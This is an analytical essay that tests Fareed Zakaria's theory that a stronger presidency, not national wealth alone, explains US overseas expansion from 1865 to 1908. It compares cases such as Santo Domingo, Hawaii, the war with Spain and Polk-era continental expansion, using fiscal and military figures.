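Cuba was a Spanish colony whose people rebelled in 1868. After Seward gave up on acquiring it, Grant tried much more energetically and also failed, according to The Mises Review. But disputes in Washington were not always between the president and Congress, and on Cuba Secretary of State Fish restrained both. In 1869 Grant signed a proclamation recognizing the rebels as a party to a lawful war, but Fish quietly kept it from taking effect. In June 1870, when many members of the House wanted to recognize the rebels, Fish persuaded Grant to send a message opposing the idea, and the House gave way.

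Three years later a Spanish warship captured the *Virginius*, which was carrying arms to the rebels under an American flag, and the Spanish authorities in Cuba executed 53 of the people aboard. The US Navy assembled its ships off Florida and found them slow and out of date. Fish settled the dispute by negotiation. He had other reasons to avoid a war, but the shortage of usable force was plain to everyone involved. Sabet's review of *From Wealth to Power* points out that Zakaria also accepts that the economic depression dampened the desire to extend American influence into Cuba. The depression was an economic cause, distinct from institutional limits such as a veto or a missing bureaucracy.

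The Senate's two-thirds rule blocked a trade treaty with Hawaii in 1870, but a later one passed. Seward's diplomats had signed the first treaty in 1867, agreeing that each country would admit many of the other's goods duty-free. The Senate left it pending for three years. On June 1, 1870, a motion to set the treaty aside failed by a single vote, 21 to 22, according to Voteview's *41st Congress > Senate > Vote 334*, and the treaty then fell well short of two-thirds. A new treaty in 1875 met familiar objections. Senator Justin Morrill of Vermont called it a "put-up job" for the sugar planters, a charge that Mitchell quotes and answers in *The Hawaiian Reciprocity Treaty*. The Senate approved the treaty by 50 to 12, according to Voteview.

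The rule was the same in both years, so it can't by itself explain why the votes went differently. Hawaii had become more important to American sugar interests, and supporters argued that the islands might otherwise turn to Britain. The 1875 treaty also barred the Hawaiian king from leasing a port to any other power. Opponents later tried to end the treaty, and in 1884 Morgan, reporting for the Foreign Relations Committee, recommended shelving their resolution. When the treaty came up for renewal, senators added the exclusive right to a naval station at Pearl Harbor, which the executive had not asked for, and approved the amended version in 1887.

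The United States gained the right to a coaling station in Samoa years before Congress funded one. In 1872 an American naval officer, Richard Meade, persuaded a chief to give the United States an exclusive naval station at Pago Pago, one of the best harbors in the South Pacific. President Grant sent the agreement to the Senate, which never acted on it. The Senate did approve a treaty of 1878, within weeks. The treaty gave the United States a nonexclusive right to a coaling station at Pago Pago, and in return the United States promised little more than to help settle Samoa's disputes with other governments. Congress did not vote money to develop the station until 1889, when Germany's ambitions in the islands had produced a crisis.

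In at least one large case, a president ended a project that the Senate had delayed. In December 1884 President Chester Arthur sent the Senate a treaty under which the United States would build a canal across Nicaragua. A majority of senators voted for it in January, but not the two-thirds needed to ratify it, and it was still before the Senate when Grover Cleveland took office in March 1885. Nine days after his inauguration, Cleveland withdrew it in *Special Message*, along with trade treaties with Spain and the Dominican Republic. He opposed the canal treaty because it would tie the United States to a foreign government and to territory abroad.

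### Was money or control the obstacle?

If the obstacle was extraction rather than direction, the government should have lacked the money for these purchases. One test is to compare the price of each purchase with the federal surplus that year. The Treasury Department's *Amount of Estimated and Actual Revenue and Expenditure of the United States* gives the surplus for each fiscal year, which ran from July to June.

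| Purchase | Price | Decision | Federal surplus that fiscal year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska | $7.2 million | House voted the money, July 1868 | $48.1 million |
| Danish islands | $7.5 million | Treaty lapsed, spring 1870 | $101.6 million |
| Santo Domingo | $1.5 million | Senate defeated the treaty, June 1870 | $101.6 million |

The Senate rejected the annexation of Santo Domingo on the last day of a fiscal year in which the federal surplus was nearly seventy times the purchase price. Governing and defending the territory would have brought further costs.

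The federal government ran a surplus every year from 1866 to 1889. During the depression of the 1870s, the surplus fell to just $2.3 million in fiscal 1874, and surpluses from 1874 to 1879 totaled only about $103 million. Money was a constraint in those years, since a president who wanted a large fleet in 1875 would have needed new taxes or loans. After revenue recovered, the surplus reached $145.5 million in 1882, more than a third of all federal revenue, and surpluses for the ten fiscal years from 1880 to 1889 totaled a little over a billion dollars.

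A government can report a surplus, though, and still have no money to spare after repaying its loans, because government accounts don't count repayments of principal as spending. Wallis makes this point about public accounts in general. How much of the surplus was spare in the 1880s depends partly on how much of the repayment was compulsory.

The law required the Treasury to put money into a sinking fund, which was set aside to retire the debt. Cleveland's *Third Annual Message* reports that after meeting this requirement, the government still had $17.9 million left in 1885, $49.4 million in 1886 and $55.6 million in 1887. Comparing his figures with the Treasury's shows that the requirement took about $46 million a year over the same period. The government then retired more debt than it had to, partly because businessmen complained that the Treasury was draining cash from the economy. In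 1887 it bought bonds before they were due and paid premiums averaging about 24 percent on one kind and 8 percent on another.

Even so, Cleveland expected the Treasury to hold $140 million by June 1888, nearly eighty times what the State Department spent in 1890. He told Congress that there was "no clear and undoubted executive power of relief" if the accumulated cash caused a financial emergency. He wasn't sure that the law let his Treasury secretary keep buying back government bonds. If the president doubted his authority to pay off the government's debts early, he was unlikely to be allowed to spend the money on coaling stations.

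The federal government's revenue came in for reasons that had little to do with foreign policy. Tariffs provided well over half of federal receipts from 1875 to 1890, according to Financial History (2019). (The Foundation for Economic Education's reviewer notes that Zakaria wrongly says the wartime tariffs ended or came down after the war.) American manufacturers fought to keep the tariffs because they limited foreign competition. The government was good at raising revenue partly because it had the support of powerful groups like these, but their support did not extend to whatever the president might want to spend the money on.

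Congress had its own uses for the revenue. In fiscal 1885, pensions, mostly for Union veterans and their families, cost $56 million, and interest on the debt cost $51 million. The army cost about $43 million and the navy $16 million, so pensions cost nearly as much as both forces combined. Congress had greatly increased pension spending in 1879 by granting veterans back payments. Pensions also gave the Republicans, who favored high tariffs, a popular way to spend the tariff revenue.

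Presidents' lack of control over money limited expansion more than the shortage of ships and trained people did in the 1880s, and probably in the years just after the war too. The shortage was real, as the *Virginius* affair showed, but it resulted mostly from how Congress chose to spend. After Congress had neglected the fleet for fifteen years, giving presidents control over money couldn't have fixed the shortage quickly. Even if Congress had given Cleveland the whole federal surplus in 1885, he would have had to wait years for battleships.

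However, Seward and Grant met their clearest refusals between 1867 and 1871, when the debt was near its peak, while the clearest evidence of idle money comes from the 1880s, when presidents were proposing fewer acquisitions. Cleveland wanted to reduce the surplus by cutting tariffs, and he warned Congress against unnecessary spending. The 1880s surplus therefore shows that the government could have afforded more expansion, but not that a president wanted to expand and was refused the money. The surpluses of about $100 million a year in the early 1870s partly fill this gap in the evidence, because Grant was seeking acquisitions then. Paying for Santo Domingo would have delayed repayment of the debt by a few days.

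### War debt and fatigue

Americans who had just fought a ruinous war might not have wanted expansion, however much power the president had. In 1870 the national debt was $2.4 billion, or about $63 per person, while the federal government collected less than $10 per person a year. Interest alone took about two-fifths of federal spending. Grant devoted much of his first inaugural address to paying off the debt, and Canto argues that this priority later undercut support in Congress for Grant's annexation treaty. In November 1867 the House had passed a resolution against further purchases of territory, citing the country's finances.

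Zakaria rejects this explanation. He grants that the war had imposed immense costs and left a debt of unprecedented size, but argues that the economy and the population were growing so fast that the debt was relatively painless. Later figures support him. By 1890 the debt had fallen to $1.1 billion, or about $18 a person, and the government had paid much of it off ahead of schedule.

Sabet thinks this misses the point. People can feel poor and tired even when the accounts show that they are recovering, and he asks whether Congress would have acted differently if they hadn't felt that way. The question is especially relevant to Zakaria because his own theory says that leaders act on the power they perceive, so he can't easily dismiss the perceptions of everyone else.

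Fatigue doesn't explain the order of events well. It should have been at its worst in 1867, when the Senate approved Alaska by 37 to 2. Three years later the Senate refused Santo Domingo at about a fifth of the price, even though the debt had become easier to bear. Senators who voted for Alaska and against Santo Domingo must have had another reason, and some may have used the debt as a respectable excuse. Fatigue explains the House better, since its members had to find the money and complained about it from the start.

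The debt also affects state power directly, because leaders can't use money abroad if their government must pay it to creditors. The Dutch Republic, for example, had high revenue but little freedom to spend it because of its interest payments. On this view, heavy debt was one reason the American state was weak in the late 1860s, so the debt and weak-state explanations overlap.

Sabet draws a stronger objection from Zakaria's own account of the early 1880s. When financial constraints seemed to loosen, Congress became more willing to increase spending in some areas, and in 1883 it authorized the navy's first modern steel warships. The Constitution hadn't changed, and Congress still controlled spending. Sabet concludes that if better finances were enough to change the policy, the structure of the government is a weaker explanation.

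Zakaria could fairly answer that Arthur, who was president in 1883, got those ships only because Congress had come to want them, and that a president with real control over the surplus would not have had to wait. But this answer weakens his argument, because if weak institutions made American policy depend on what Congress wanted, then the reasons for Congress's preferences must explain part of the thirty-year delay.

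## A stronger presidency and expansion, 1889–1908

From the late 1870s, presidents began to win more of their fights with Congress, and the federal government slowly built a steel navy and a partly professional civil service. Zakaria thinks these changes let American leaders use wealth the country had already had for years.

Accounts of Zakaria's argument give different dates for the shift of power to the president. Alan Ryan's Times Higher Education review dates it from the mid-1880s. Amr Sabet's review of *From Wealth to Power* puts central decision-makers in control by 1890, but also places the birth of the modern presidency under William McKinley, who took office in 1897. In a passage that Rose quotes, Zakaria says the executive could bypass or coerce Congress by the mid-1890s. The date matters because a treaty to annex Hawaii failed in 1893, which counts against the theory only if the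 state was already strong.

### What changed in the government

The early fights between presidents and Congress were mostly about federal jobs. Senators in the 1870s expected to choose the federal officials in their own states. In 1878 President Rutherford Hayes suspended the two men who ran the New York customs house, which collected most of the country's tariff revenue, and the Senate eventually accepted his replacements. The next year Congress attached limits on the policing of elections to bills the government needed, and Hayes vetoed one after another until Congress mostly gave way. James Garfield won another fight over New York jobs in 1881. In 1887 Congress repealed the Tenure of Office Act, which had required the Senate's consent before a president could dismiss many officials. Andrew Johnson had been impeached mainly for breaking that law.

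A disappointed office-seeker shot Garfield in July 1881, and the murder helped reformers pass the Pendleton Act of 1883. The act made applicants for some federal jobs take an examination and let the president extend the rule to other jobs by order.

| | 1880–81 | 1890–91 | 1900–01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal civilian employees | 100,000 | 157,000 | 239,000 |
| Of these, outside the Post Office | 44,000 | 62,000 | 103,000 |
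| Share of jobs under merit rules | none | 22% | 44% |
| State Department staff in Washington | 80 | 76 | about 90 |
| Navy officers and sailors | 9,400 | 9,200 | 18,800 |
| Navy spending | $14 million | $22 million | $56 million |

These figures slightly overstate the change. More than half of the new employees worked for the Post Office, which had no part in foreign expansion, and the State Department hardly grew until after 1900. Merit rules made officials more competent, but they also took away jobs that a president could trade for votes in Congress, so the reform increased the government's capacity more than the president's control.

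The navy changed most. In 1883 Congress authorized only four steel warships, three cruisers and a dispatch boat. In 1890 it authorized three of the twenty battleships Tracy wanted, calling them "coast-line" battleships to reassure members who feared foreign adventures. By the spring of 1898 the navy had four first-class battleships, and in December 1907 Theodore Roosevelt sent sixteen around the world. Much of the growth came before the war with Spain. Navy spending rose from $16 million in fiscal 1885 to about $35 million in fiscal 1897.

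The government did not become richer in those years. Federal revenue fell from $403 million in fiscal 1890 to $348 million in fiscal 1897, because of the depression that began in 1893 and changes in the tariff. The Treasury had a surplus of about $100 million when Ulysses Grant failed to get Santo Domingo, but it had run a deficit four years in a row when McKinley went to war. If state power rose before 1898, it rose in direction and in the ships and officials that earlier spending had paid for, while extraction was if anything lower. The government could still borrow. When it offered the public $200 million in bonds in June 1898, investors asked for several times that amount.

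### Hawaii

President Benjamin Harrison, who took office in 1889, had more freedom to act abroad than his predecessors. The tariff law of 1890 let him impose duties on sugar, coffee and a few other goods from countries that did not treat American exports fairly. He used the threat of these duties to make about ten trade agreements, none of which needed a Senate vote. Twenty years earlier, the Senate had blocked a trade treaty with Hawaii. Congress had delegated this power to the president, however, and took it back in 1894.

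In January 1893 a group made up largely of white businessmen and lawyers overthrew the Hawaiian queen. The American minister in Honolulu sympathized with them, and about 160 sailors and marines landed from the *Boston*, one of the steel cruisers of 1883. Harrison signed a treaty of annexation within a month and sent it to the Senate less than three weeks before he left office. Grover Cleveland, returning as president, withdrew it five days after his inauguration. The Washington Examiner's *A model president for our moment* explains that Cleveland abhorred American meddling in Hawaii.

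Cleveland's decision is awkward for Zakaria's argument if the state was already strong in 1890. Congress did not stop him from taking the islands, and the ships and the treaty were ready. He didn't want the islands, and he used his control over foreign policy to prevent an expansion.

In June 1897, McKinley signed a new treaty to annex Hawaii, but its supporters couldn't get the two-thirds vote it needed in the Senate. In 1898, after the war with Spain had begun, they turned instead to a joint resolution, which needed only a majority in each house. The House passed it by 209 to 91 in June and the Senate by 42 to 21 in July.

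The president did partly get around the Senate, as is often said, but Congress still had to vote. Grant had suggested the same device for Santo Domingo in 1870 and got only a commission of inquiry, so the shortcut was available to a weak president too. The change was in Congress, where majorities in both houses now wanted the territory, partly because the navy was fighting in the Philippines and Hawaii lay on the way. The 42 votes in favor were also exactly two-thirds of the 63 cast, so a treaty might conceivably have passed on the same day, although senators might have stayed away or paired their absences differently under the stricter rule.

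### The war with Spain

Cubans had rebelled against Spain again in 1895. On February 15, 1898, the battleship *Maine* blew up in Havana harbor, killing about 260 men, and many Americans blamed Spain. Three weeks later Congress voted unanimously to give McKinley $50 million for national defense, to spend at his discretion. No president of the 1870s or 1880s had received a comparable fund in peacetime.

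Zakaria presents McKinley as bold, which is not how historians have usually seen him. In the weeks before the war, Congress was more eager to fight than he was, and it pledged that the United States would not annex Cuba. The idea of a determined president dragging along a reluctant Congress therefore describes the start of the war poorly, but it fits what McKinley did once the war was under way better. After Commodore George Dewey destroyed the Spanish fleet in Manila Bay on May 1, McKinley sent an army to the Philippines without asking Congress whether it wanted the islands. By the time senators saw a peace treaty, American troops held Manila.

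McKinley also managed the Senate better than Grant had. He put three senators on the commission that negotiated the peace, including a Democrat, George Gray, who had argued against taking the Philippines. Under the treaty, Spain gave up Cuba, ceded Puerto Rico and Guam, and ceded the Philippines for $20 million. On February 6, 1899, the Senate approved the treaty by 57 to 27, one vote more than it needed. Gray voted for it, and McKinley made him a federal judge the next month.

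The treaty would have failed if two senators had switched sides. A two-thirds majority was nearly as hard to assemble in 1899 as in 1870, and McKinley succeeded through skill, victory and an army already in place. Historians disagree about why he and others wanted an empire. The Miller Center's *William McKinley* lists explanations ranging from foreign markets and strategy to ideas of moral duty and manhood, none of them fully satisfactory. It does, however, report growing agreement that he helped create the modern presidency.

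### China, Panama and the Dominican Republic

In the summer of 1900 a Chinese movement known in English as the Boxers besieged the foreign legations in Peking, with support from the Chinese court. McKinley sent several thousand troops, many of them stationed in the Philippines, to join an international relief force. He did not consult Congress, which had adjourned. According to a Macmillan history textbook, the United States used the crisis to uphold its claim to an "open door" in China, meaning equal access to trade for all foreign countries.

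In a passage that Gordon quotes in The Mises Review, Zakaria writes that no president before McKinley had used force against a recognized government without a declaration of war. The claim depends heavily on the word "recognized". In 1871, under Grant, about 650 Americans landed in Korea, stormed several forts and killed more than 200 Koreans, also without a vote in Congress. The United States had no treaty with Korea until 1882, so the claim may still hold. Even so, weak presidents could use the forces they had. McKinley had larger forces, including an army already in the Philippines because of the previous war.

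Panama belonged to Colombia in 1903, when the Colombian senate rejected a treaty that would have let the United States build a canal there. Panamanians revolted on November 3, and American warships kept Colombia from landing troops to suppress the revolt. Roosevelt recognized the new country three days later and had a canal treaty within another two weeks. The U.S. Senate approved it by 66 to 14. Roosevelt acted quickly and on his own authority, and some members of Congress disliked his methods, but Congress had already voted in 1902 to build a canal in Panama and provided $40 million to buy the rights of a French company.

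The clearest case of a president overriding the Senate took place in the Dominican Republic, which Grant had failed to annex in 1870 because the Senate refused. The Dominican government could not pay its foreign debts, and in early 1905 Roosevelt sent the Senate an agreement under which Americans would collect the country's customs duties and pass more than half to its creditors. The Senate adjourned without voting. Roosevelt put the plan into effect anyway, as a temporary arrangement between the two governments, and American officials ran the customs houses for two years before the Senate approved a revised treaty in 1907. Annexing a country is a much larger step than running its customs houses, so the two cases are not fully comparable, but the president now had a way to act when the Senate would not.

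### Fifty-four opportunities

Zakaria looked beyond well-known episodes. He listed 54 occasions between 1865 and 1908 when the United States could have expanded its interests abroad, and recorded what happened on each. The Foundation for Economic Education's review of *From Wealth to Power* gives the totals.

| Period | Opportunities | Led to expansion | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1865–1889 | 22 | 6 | 27% |
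| 1889–1908 | 32 | 25 | 78% |

The rate nearly tripled. The list surely omits some opportunities, since a proposal that officials quietly dropped leaves less evidence than a war. But Zakaria would have had to overlook about sixty failures after 1889 for the later rate to fall to the earlier one. The cases are also not independent, because several of the successes came out of the war with Spain. If, say, ten of the 25 did, and one counted them as a single case, the later rate would still be 16 out of 23, or 70 percent. So the United States expanded much more readily in the second period, even on a less generous count.

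The comparison can't explain the difference, because the economy was also larger after 1889, the European powers and Japan were dividing up what remained of Asia and the Pacific, and different men were president. Zakaria's central claim is that state power matters more than national power, but both rose between his two periods. A classical realist who allowed for a delay between growing wealth and expansion would expect the same two percentages. Only the earlier period provides evidence that distinguishes the theories, since the country was already rich then and its presidents tried to expand but mostly failed.

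Zakaria also judged which theory best fitted each of those 22 cases. According to Sabet, he assigned 15 to his own theory and two to defensive realism, and found five too unclear to call. Two seems very low, since defensive realists expect a safe country not to expand. The count makes sense only if Zakaria considered what presidents attempted as well as what happened. A president who tries to acquire a Caribbean island when nobody is threatening the United States doesn't fit defensive realism, even if the Senate stops him.

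### Whether the theory could have failed the test

Gordon calls the scoring worthless. Zakaria counts both decisions to expand and decisions not to expand as confirmations of his theory, so in Gordon's view the theory "will always come out right".

That isn't literally true, because Zakaria counted only 15 of the 22 cases as support for his theory. A better reply is that expansion and failure to expand can both support the theory, because it links expansion to a strong state and failure to a weak one. Similarly, a doctor who says that a drug works only at a high dose can point both to patients who recovered on high doses and to patients who didn't recover on low ones. Zakaria's theory would be wrong if weak presidents usually got the expansion they wanted, or if strong presidents wanted expansion and usually failed. The six expansions before 1889 and the seven refusals afterwards are therefore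 the first cases to examine. Alaska, one of the six, was a success for an unusually weak president.

The reply works only if Zakaria measured state power before looking at whether the country expanded. Legro and Moravcsik (1999), in *Is Anybody Still a Realist?*, think he did not. They object that he has no general theory of what makes a government more or less able to draw on its society. He allows that technology, ideology, institutions, parties, culture and race can all affect it. With a list that long, a historian can nearly always find something that weakened the state when expansion failed and something that strengthened it when expansion succeeded. Rose, who is much more sympathetic to Zakaria, concedes that the looseness of neoclassical realism makes it harder to falsify and that this is a serious weakness.

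Gordon is wrong about the logic but has found a real problem with the evidence. Readers of the book come away with different dates for when the state became strong, and the date can change whether a case supports the theory. If the state became strong in the mid-1880s, Harrison's failure to annex Hawaii in 1893 counts against the theory. If it became strong in the mid-1890s, the same failure supports the theory, but Harrison's more active diplomacy then needs explaining. Someone scoring the cases would have to set the date from laws, budgets and staffing before looking at Hawaii.

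Legro and Moravcsik also question whether Zakaria's finding about Congress, even if correct, supports realism. Much of his evidence concerns a legislature that keeps the executive from using force unless the expected losses are small. That is a standard liberal explanation of why democracies are cautious abroad, and they doubt that earlier realists would have recognized it as their own.

### Whether wealth built the state

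Sabet objects that state power and national power are not separate causes. Zakaria himself says the presidency grew stronger partly because Congress's bid for supremacy was exhausted, and partly because of the bureaucracy that economic growth required. In that case, Sabet argues, national power explains state power, and the theory loses its independent variable.

Some of the figures support him. The Post Office grew because a richer and more literate country sent more mail. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 because railways had become big enough to need regulating. A farming country of the same size would probably have developed a large postal service and a railway regulator later.

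However, Rose treats the strength of the state as an intervening variable, so national wealth can build the state and the state can still determine when that wealth has an effect abroad. For Zakaria's argument to hold, wealth or state strength must sometimes change without the other.

Some evidence suggests that the American government's power did not simply follow the country's wealth. The economy grew quickly from the end of the Civil War, but for about fifteen years the government's military strength fell or stood still. Federal revenue was no larger a share of the economy in 1890 than in 1880. Several of the steps that strengthened the presidency also had political causes that are hard to trace to industrial growth, such as Garfield's murder and Hayes's quarrels with senators. If a few of these events had gone differently, the country would have been just as rich, but presidents would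 have had less control over its government.

Sabet's objection is therefore stronger over fifty years than over ten. A theorist who looks only at wealth will probably be right eventually, because rich countries tend to build capable governments. But in 1885 the same theorist would have expected an American empire immediately, and it came thirteen years later. One country's history is not enough to establish how long the delay should be, or whether growth must always produce a stronger state.

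Expansion may also have strengthened the state. LaFeber argues in *The American Search for Opportunity, 1865–1913* that Americans spread disorder abroad, which gave rise to an imperial presidency at home. The army, for example, had about 28,000 men in 1897 and never returned to that size after the war, because it now had to hold the Philippines. McKinley could send troops to China partly because the war had left a larger army in the Philippines. The events of 1900 and 1905 are therefore weak evidence for Zakaria's theory. The evidence from before 1898 is better but thin, consisting mostly of a larger navy, trade agreements and tougher diplomacy, with little new territory.

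### Threat and security

Zakaria also argues against defensive realism. He argues that threats usually made the United States pull back, while "greater security bred greater activism and expansion". Ryan thinks Zakaria's attack on defensive realism succeeds better than the defense of his own theory. Another reviewer of *From Wealth to Power* agrees that defensive realism fails if one defines security and threat objectively.

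Relations with Chile fit the claim well. In 1881 Secretary of State James Blaine tried to keep Chile from taking territory from Peru. Chile had modern ironclads that no American ship could match, and in 1882 Blaine's successor dropped the effort. In 1891 a mob in Valparaíso killed two American sailors. The United States had several steel cruisers by then, and Harrison came close to asking Congress for war. Chile apologized and paid $75,000. The United States backed down when it was vulnerable and pressed its demands when it was safe. But it was safe because it had become stronger, so both episodes also fit the simpler idea that governments press weaker opponents and avoid stronger ones. Security and power rose together in these decades, so Zakaria can't easily attribute the activism to just one of them.

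Geography separates them a little better, because the oceans had protected the United States long before it had a modern fleet. Many scholars expect such insular powers to expand less, since water makes conquest difficult. *Revisiting Insularity and Expansion* (2022) points out that some have nevertheless been very expansionist. This counts against the view that safe countries don't expand, but it doesn't explain why the United States, which was just as insular in 1875, waited to do so.

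Other writers see fear behind much of what happened after 1889. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *We May Dominate the World*, Sean Mirski attributes the annexation of Hawaii, the war with Spain and the later occupations in the Caribbean to American fear of expansionist rivals. In The Spectator's summary, *Visiting a forgotten chapter in American history*, a defensive strategy of keeping Europeans out became aggressive expansion because Washington worried that a rival would step in wherever a neighbor collapsed. Sabet complains that Zakaria says little about the Monroe Doctrine, and suspects he neglected it because it would have supported the defensive realists' case.

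Zakaria could answer that nearly every expanding government claims to fear a rival. Dates help distinguish real fears from excuses. If a government wanted a territory before the rival appeared, the rival can't be the original reason.

Harrison tried to annex Hawaii in 1893, four years before the scare over Japan. By 1897 Japanese workers made up about a quarter of the islands' population, as the Washington Examiner notes, and Japan had sent a warship after Hawaii turned some migrants away. The scare probably sped up McKinley's annexation treaty, but it didn't win him the two-thirds of the Senate he needed. Similarly, in the Philippines, a strong German squadron gathered in Manila Bay only after Dewey had won there, so it can't explain why he attacked. The National Interest's *Bringing Back McKinley* argues that Germany, or possibly Japan, would have made the islands a protectorate if the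 United States had left. That may well be true, and it is a reason for keeping them.

In the Caribbean, fear of European intervention preceded American expansion. In December 1902 Britain, Germany and Italy blockaded Venezuela to collect debts. Two years later Roosevelt announced that the United States would intervene in Latin American countries that misgoverned themselves or failed to pay their debts, so that Europeans would have no reason to. Within months the United States took over the collection of Dominican customs revenue, while European creditors were pressing for payment. Defensive realists can fairly cite this case as support, although Roosevelt could act on his fear only because he had the ships and could bypass the Senate.

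## Expansion by a small central government before the Civil War

Between 1803 and 1848, when its central government was small, the United States acquired about 2.1 million square miles of North America. That is more than a hundred times the area of the Dominican Republic, which Ulysses Grant failed to annex in 1870. If a country needed a strong central government to expand, the United States should have expanded least when its government was smallest.

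| Territory | Year | Square miles | How the United States acquired it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Louisiana | 1803 | 827,000 | Bought from France for $15 million |
| Florida | 1819 | 72,000 | Treaty with Spain; Washington paid up to $5 million of Americans' claims against Spain |
| Texas | 1845 | 390,000 | Joint resolution of Congress |
| Oregon | 1846 | 286,000 | Treaty dividing the region with Britain |
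| Mexican cession | 1848 | 529,000 | War, then a payment of $15 million |

The Foundation for Economic Education's 1999 review of *From Wealth to Power* makes this point against Zakaria. The United States acquired more than half of the land in the table under James Polk, president from 1845 to 1849. (Congress gave final approval to the annexation of Texas four days before his inauguration, and he completed it.) Yet his government was far weaker than Grover Cleveland's in the 1880s.

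| | Under Polk, 1845 | Under Cleveland, 1885 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal revenue | $30 million | $324 million |
| Revenue per person | about $1.50 | about $5.70 |
| Army | 8,500 | 27,000 |
| Navy | about 11,000 | about 10,000 |
| Federal civilian employees | 18,000 (in 1841) | 100,000 (in 1881) |

Consumer prices were about the same in both years, so inflation doesn't explain the gap in revenue. Only the navy was as large under Polk. Nearly four-fifths of the civilian employees of 1841 worked for the Post Office, and fewer than 4,000 did everything else.

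Zakaria's cases begin in 1865, so they don't include any of these acquisitions. His hypothesis is also about relative increases in state power, so a small government could fit it if that government was growing. But federal revenue per person was lower in 1845 than in 1803, when it was about $1.90. An increase is hard to find unless one compares the United States with its neighbors.

### Weak neighbors, free presidents and cheap land

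The comparison with Mexico supports Zakaria's argument, because if state power is relative, a weak government can gain territory from a weaker one. The Mexican government was close to bankrupt in 1846, and its presidency changed hands several times during the war. Napoleon sold Louisiana after losing an army in Haiti and with another war against Britain approaching.

A weak neighbor made expansion easier but didn't guarantee it, and expansion was also possible against a strong rival. Britain was powerful, but the United States still got a large part of Oregon after Polk gave up his claim to the northern half. The Dominican Republic of 1870 was weaker than Mexico, and its president offered to join the United States, but the United States did not annex it.

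Frymer, in *A Rush and a Push and the Land Is Ours*, objects that the claim that the young republic had no serious enemies ignores the Indian nations. In 1789 Henry Knox, the Secretary of War, estimated that they had 14,000 warriors south of the Ohio River and 5,000 north of it, and he feared that they might unite with Spanish help. The American army then had fewer than a thousand men. By the 1830s the government was strong enough to force nearly 100,000 people west across the Mississippi, reportedly with tens of thousands of casualties. But removal and the wars against the Seminoles in Florida dominated the federal budget.

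Presidents before the Civil War were bound by the same constitutional rules as later presidents, which counts against another possible defense, that they had more freedom to act. In June 1844 the Senate rejected a treaty to annex Texas by 35 to 16. Supporters then turned to a joint resolution, as McKinley's allies did for Hawaii half a century later, and it passed the Senate by 27 to 25.

Polk's command of the army helped him greatly, but Grant had the same power and used it when he sent warships to protect the Dominican president without asking Congress. In January 1846 Polk ordered troops into a strip of land that both Texas and Mexico claimed. When Mexican soldiers attacked them in April, he told Congress that a war already existed, and both houses voted for it within days by enormous margins. He had more trouble getting money. In August 1846 he asked for $2 million to help him negotiate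 a peace, but the House added a ban on slavery in any land taken from Mexico, and the Senate adjourned without voting. Congress gave him $3 million the following March.

Still, this defense has some merit. Polk governed before Congress limited the president's power to dismiss officials and impeached Andrew Johnson, and he used federal jobs to keep his party in line. But Cleveland's revenue was about eleven times Polk's, so Polk would have had to control about eleven times as large a share of his revenue as Cleveland did to have as much money to spend. That seems unlikely, since Polk struggled to get $2 million.

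A president also needs less freedom from Congress when the two agree. Sparrow (2018) describes a consensus among policymakers and politically active Americans that the country should become larger, more populous and wealthier, despite fierce fights over particular cases such as Texas. This consensus is an alternative to any explanation based on the government's strength. The Foundation for Economic Education's reviewer goes further and argues that the ideology of the people in control determines whether a state with enough resources will use force abroad.

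The purchase prices contradict the remaining defense, that expanding over land requires less money than expanding overseas. Louisiana cost more than a year's federal revenue, and the government borrowed most of the money. Santo Domingo would have cost less than two days' revenue in 1870. The war with Mexico cost even more than Louisiana. Federal spending rose from $23 million in fiscal 1845 to $57 million in fiscal 1847, the army grew to about 47,000 men, and the national debt roughly quadrupled.

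So the small government of 1845 could grow much larger within two years when Congress agreed to it. The peacetime figures in the table leave out this ability to borrow and recruit, which may have mattered more than anything the government already had.

The defense is more convincing about what happened after an acquisition. Sales of public land provided nearly half of federal revenue in 1836, and settlers built their own houses, fed themselves and often did their own fighting. A naval base in the Caribbean would have had neither land sales nor settlers to support it.

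### Settlers in place of soldiers

Frymer, a political scientist, divides continental expansion into three overlapping phases. The government obtained the claims of other recognized countries, such as France and Mexico. It then took the land from the Indian nations, by treaty or by force. Finally, it filled the territory with settlers and turned it into U.S. states. His argument, which he developed into the book *Building an American Empire* (2017), is mainly about the last phase. He thinks federal land policy let a government with a small army and few officials decide where people settled, and therefore which land it could hold.

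The government at first restrained settlement, because settlers who scattered across the frontier could start wars it couldn't afford, or break away and form their own countries. George Washington wanted settlement to advance in compact steps. Congress forbade people to settle beyond a boundary line, required surveys before land went on sale, and had the army evict squatters. Thomas Jefferson wanted the country to be "full on this side" of the Mississippi before it moved further west.

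In contested places, by contrast, the government tried to attract settlers quickly. It gave veterans more than 61 million acres, much of it in exposed areas where they could serve as a buffer. One tract in Illinois, for soldiers of the War of 1812, covered 3.5 million acres next to Indian land. Between 1800 and 1850 the army usually had about 10,000 men, too few to garrison the whole frontier.

Florida is the clearest example. The Second Seminole War began in 1835, when the government tried to force the Seminoles to move west. It became the second most expensive war the country had fought, and the army could not finish it. In 1839 Senator Thomas Hart Benton of Missouri proposed giving land to armed settlers. Thomas Lawson, the army's surgeon general, argued that the Seminoles would then have to attack settlers in defended positions, whereas soldiers had been searching for Seminoles in country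 the Seminoles knew well. Thomas Jesup, who had commanded in Florida, no longer thought the army could beat the Seminoles and wanted to "let them be crowded by settlers" until they agreed to leave.

The Armed Occupation Act of 1842 offered 160 acres south of Gainesville, Florida, to anyone who was armed and willing to build a house, live there for several years and defend the land. The plot had to be more than two miles from a fort, because the government wanted settlers where it had no soldiers. Women could claim land if they had sons or slaves able to bear arms. Within a year, 1,500 people had moved to St. Lucie, on the Atlantic coast. By 1844 settlers had patented 1,250 claims covering about 200,000 acres.

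At the usual minimum price of $1.25 an acre, the land the government gave up was worth about $250,000, while the war had cost tens of millions of dollars. Because Washington gave the settlers land instead of money, its budget and troop counts did not include them.

Frymer calls the act a success, but soldiers had killed or deported most of Florida's Seminoles before it passed in 1842, and the army declared the war over ten days after it became law. The settlers also defended the land poorly. In 1849, most of the colony near St. Lucie fled after a few Seminoles attacked. The act helped the government hold land that it had already conquered at great expense, which is a smaller achievement than conquering it with settlers.

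Britain had accepted the Oregon border in 1846, so the land grants Congress later made there could help only against the Indian nations. Congress let settlers claim land before surveyors had reached it, and a law of 1850 gave away more than 2.5 million acres. Willard Hall, a congressman from Missouri, told the House in 1848 that such grants were meant to recruit an "army of occupation". About 5,000 Americans had reached Oregon by 1845, which strengthened the American claim against Britain, but most lived south of the Columbia River, and the dispute was mainly over the land north of it.

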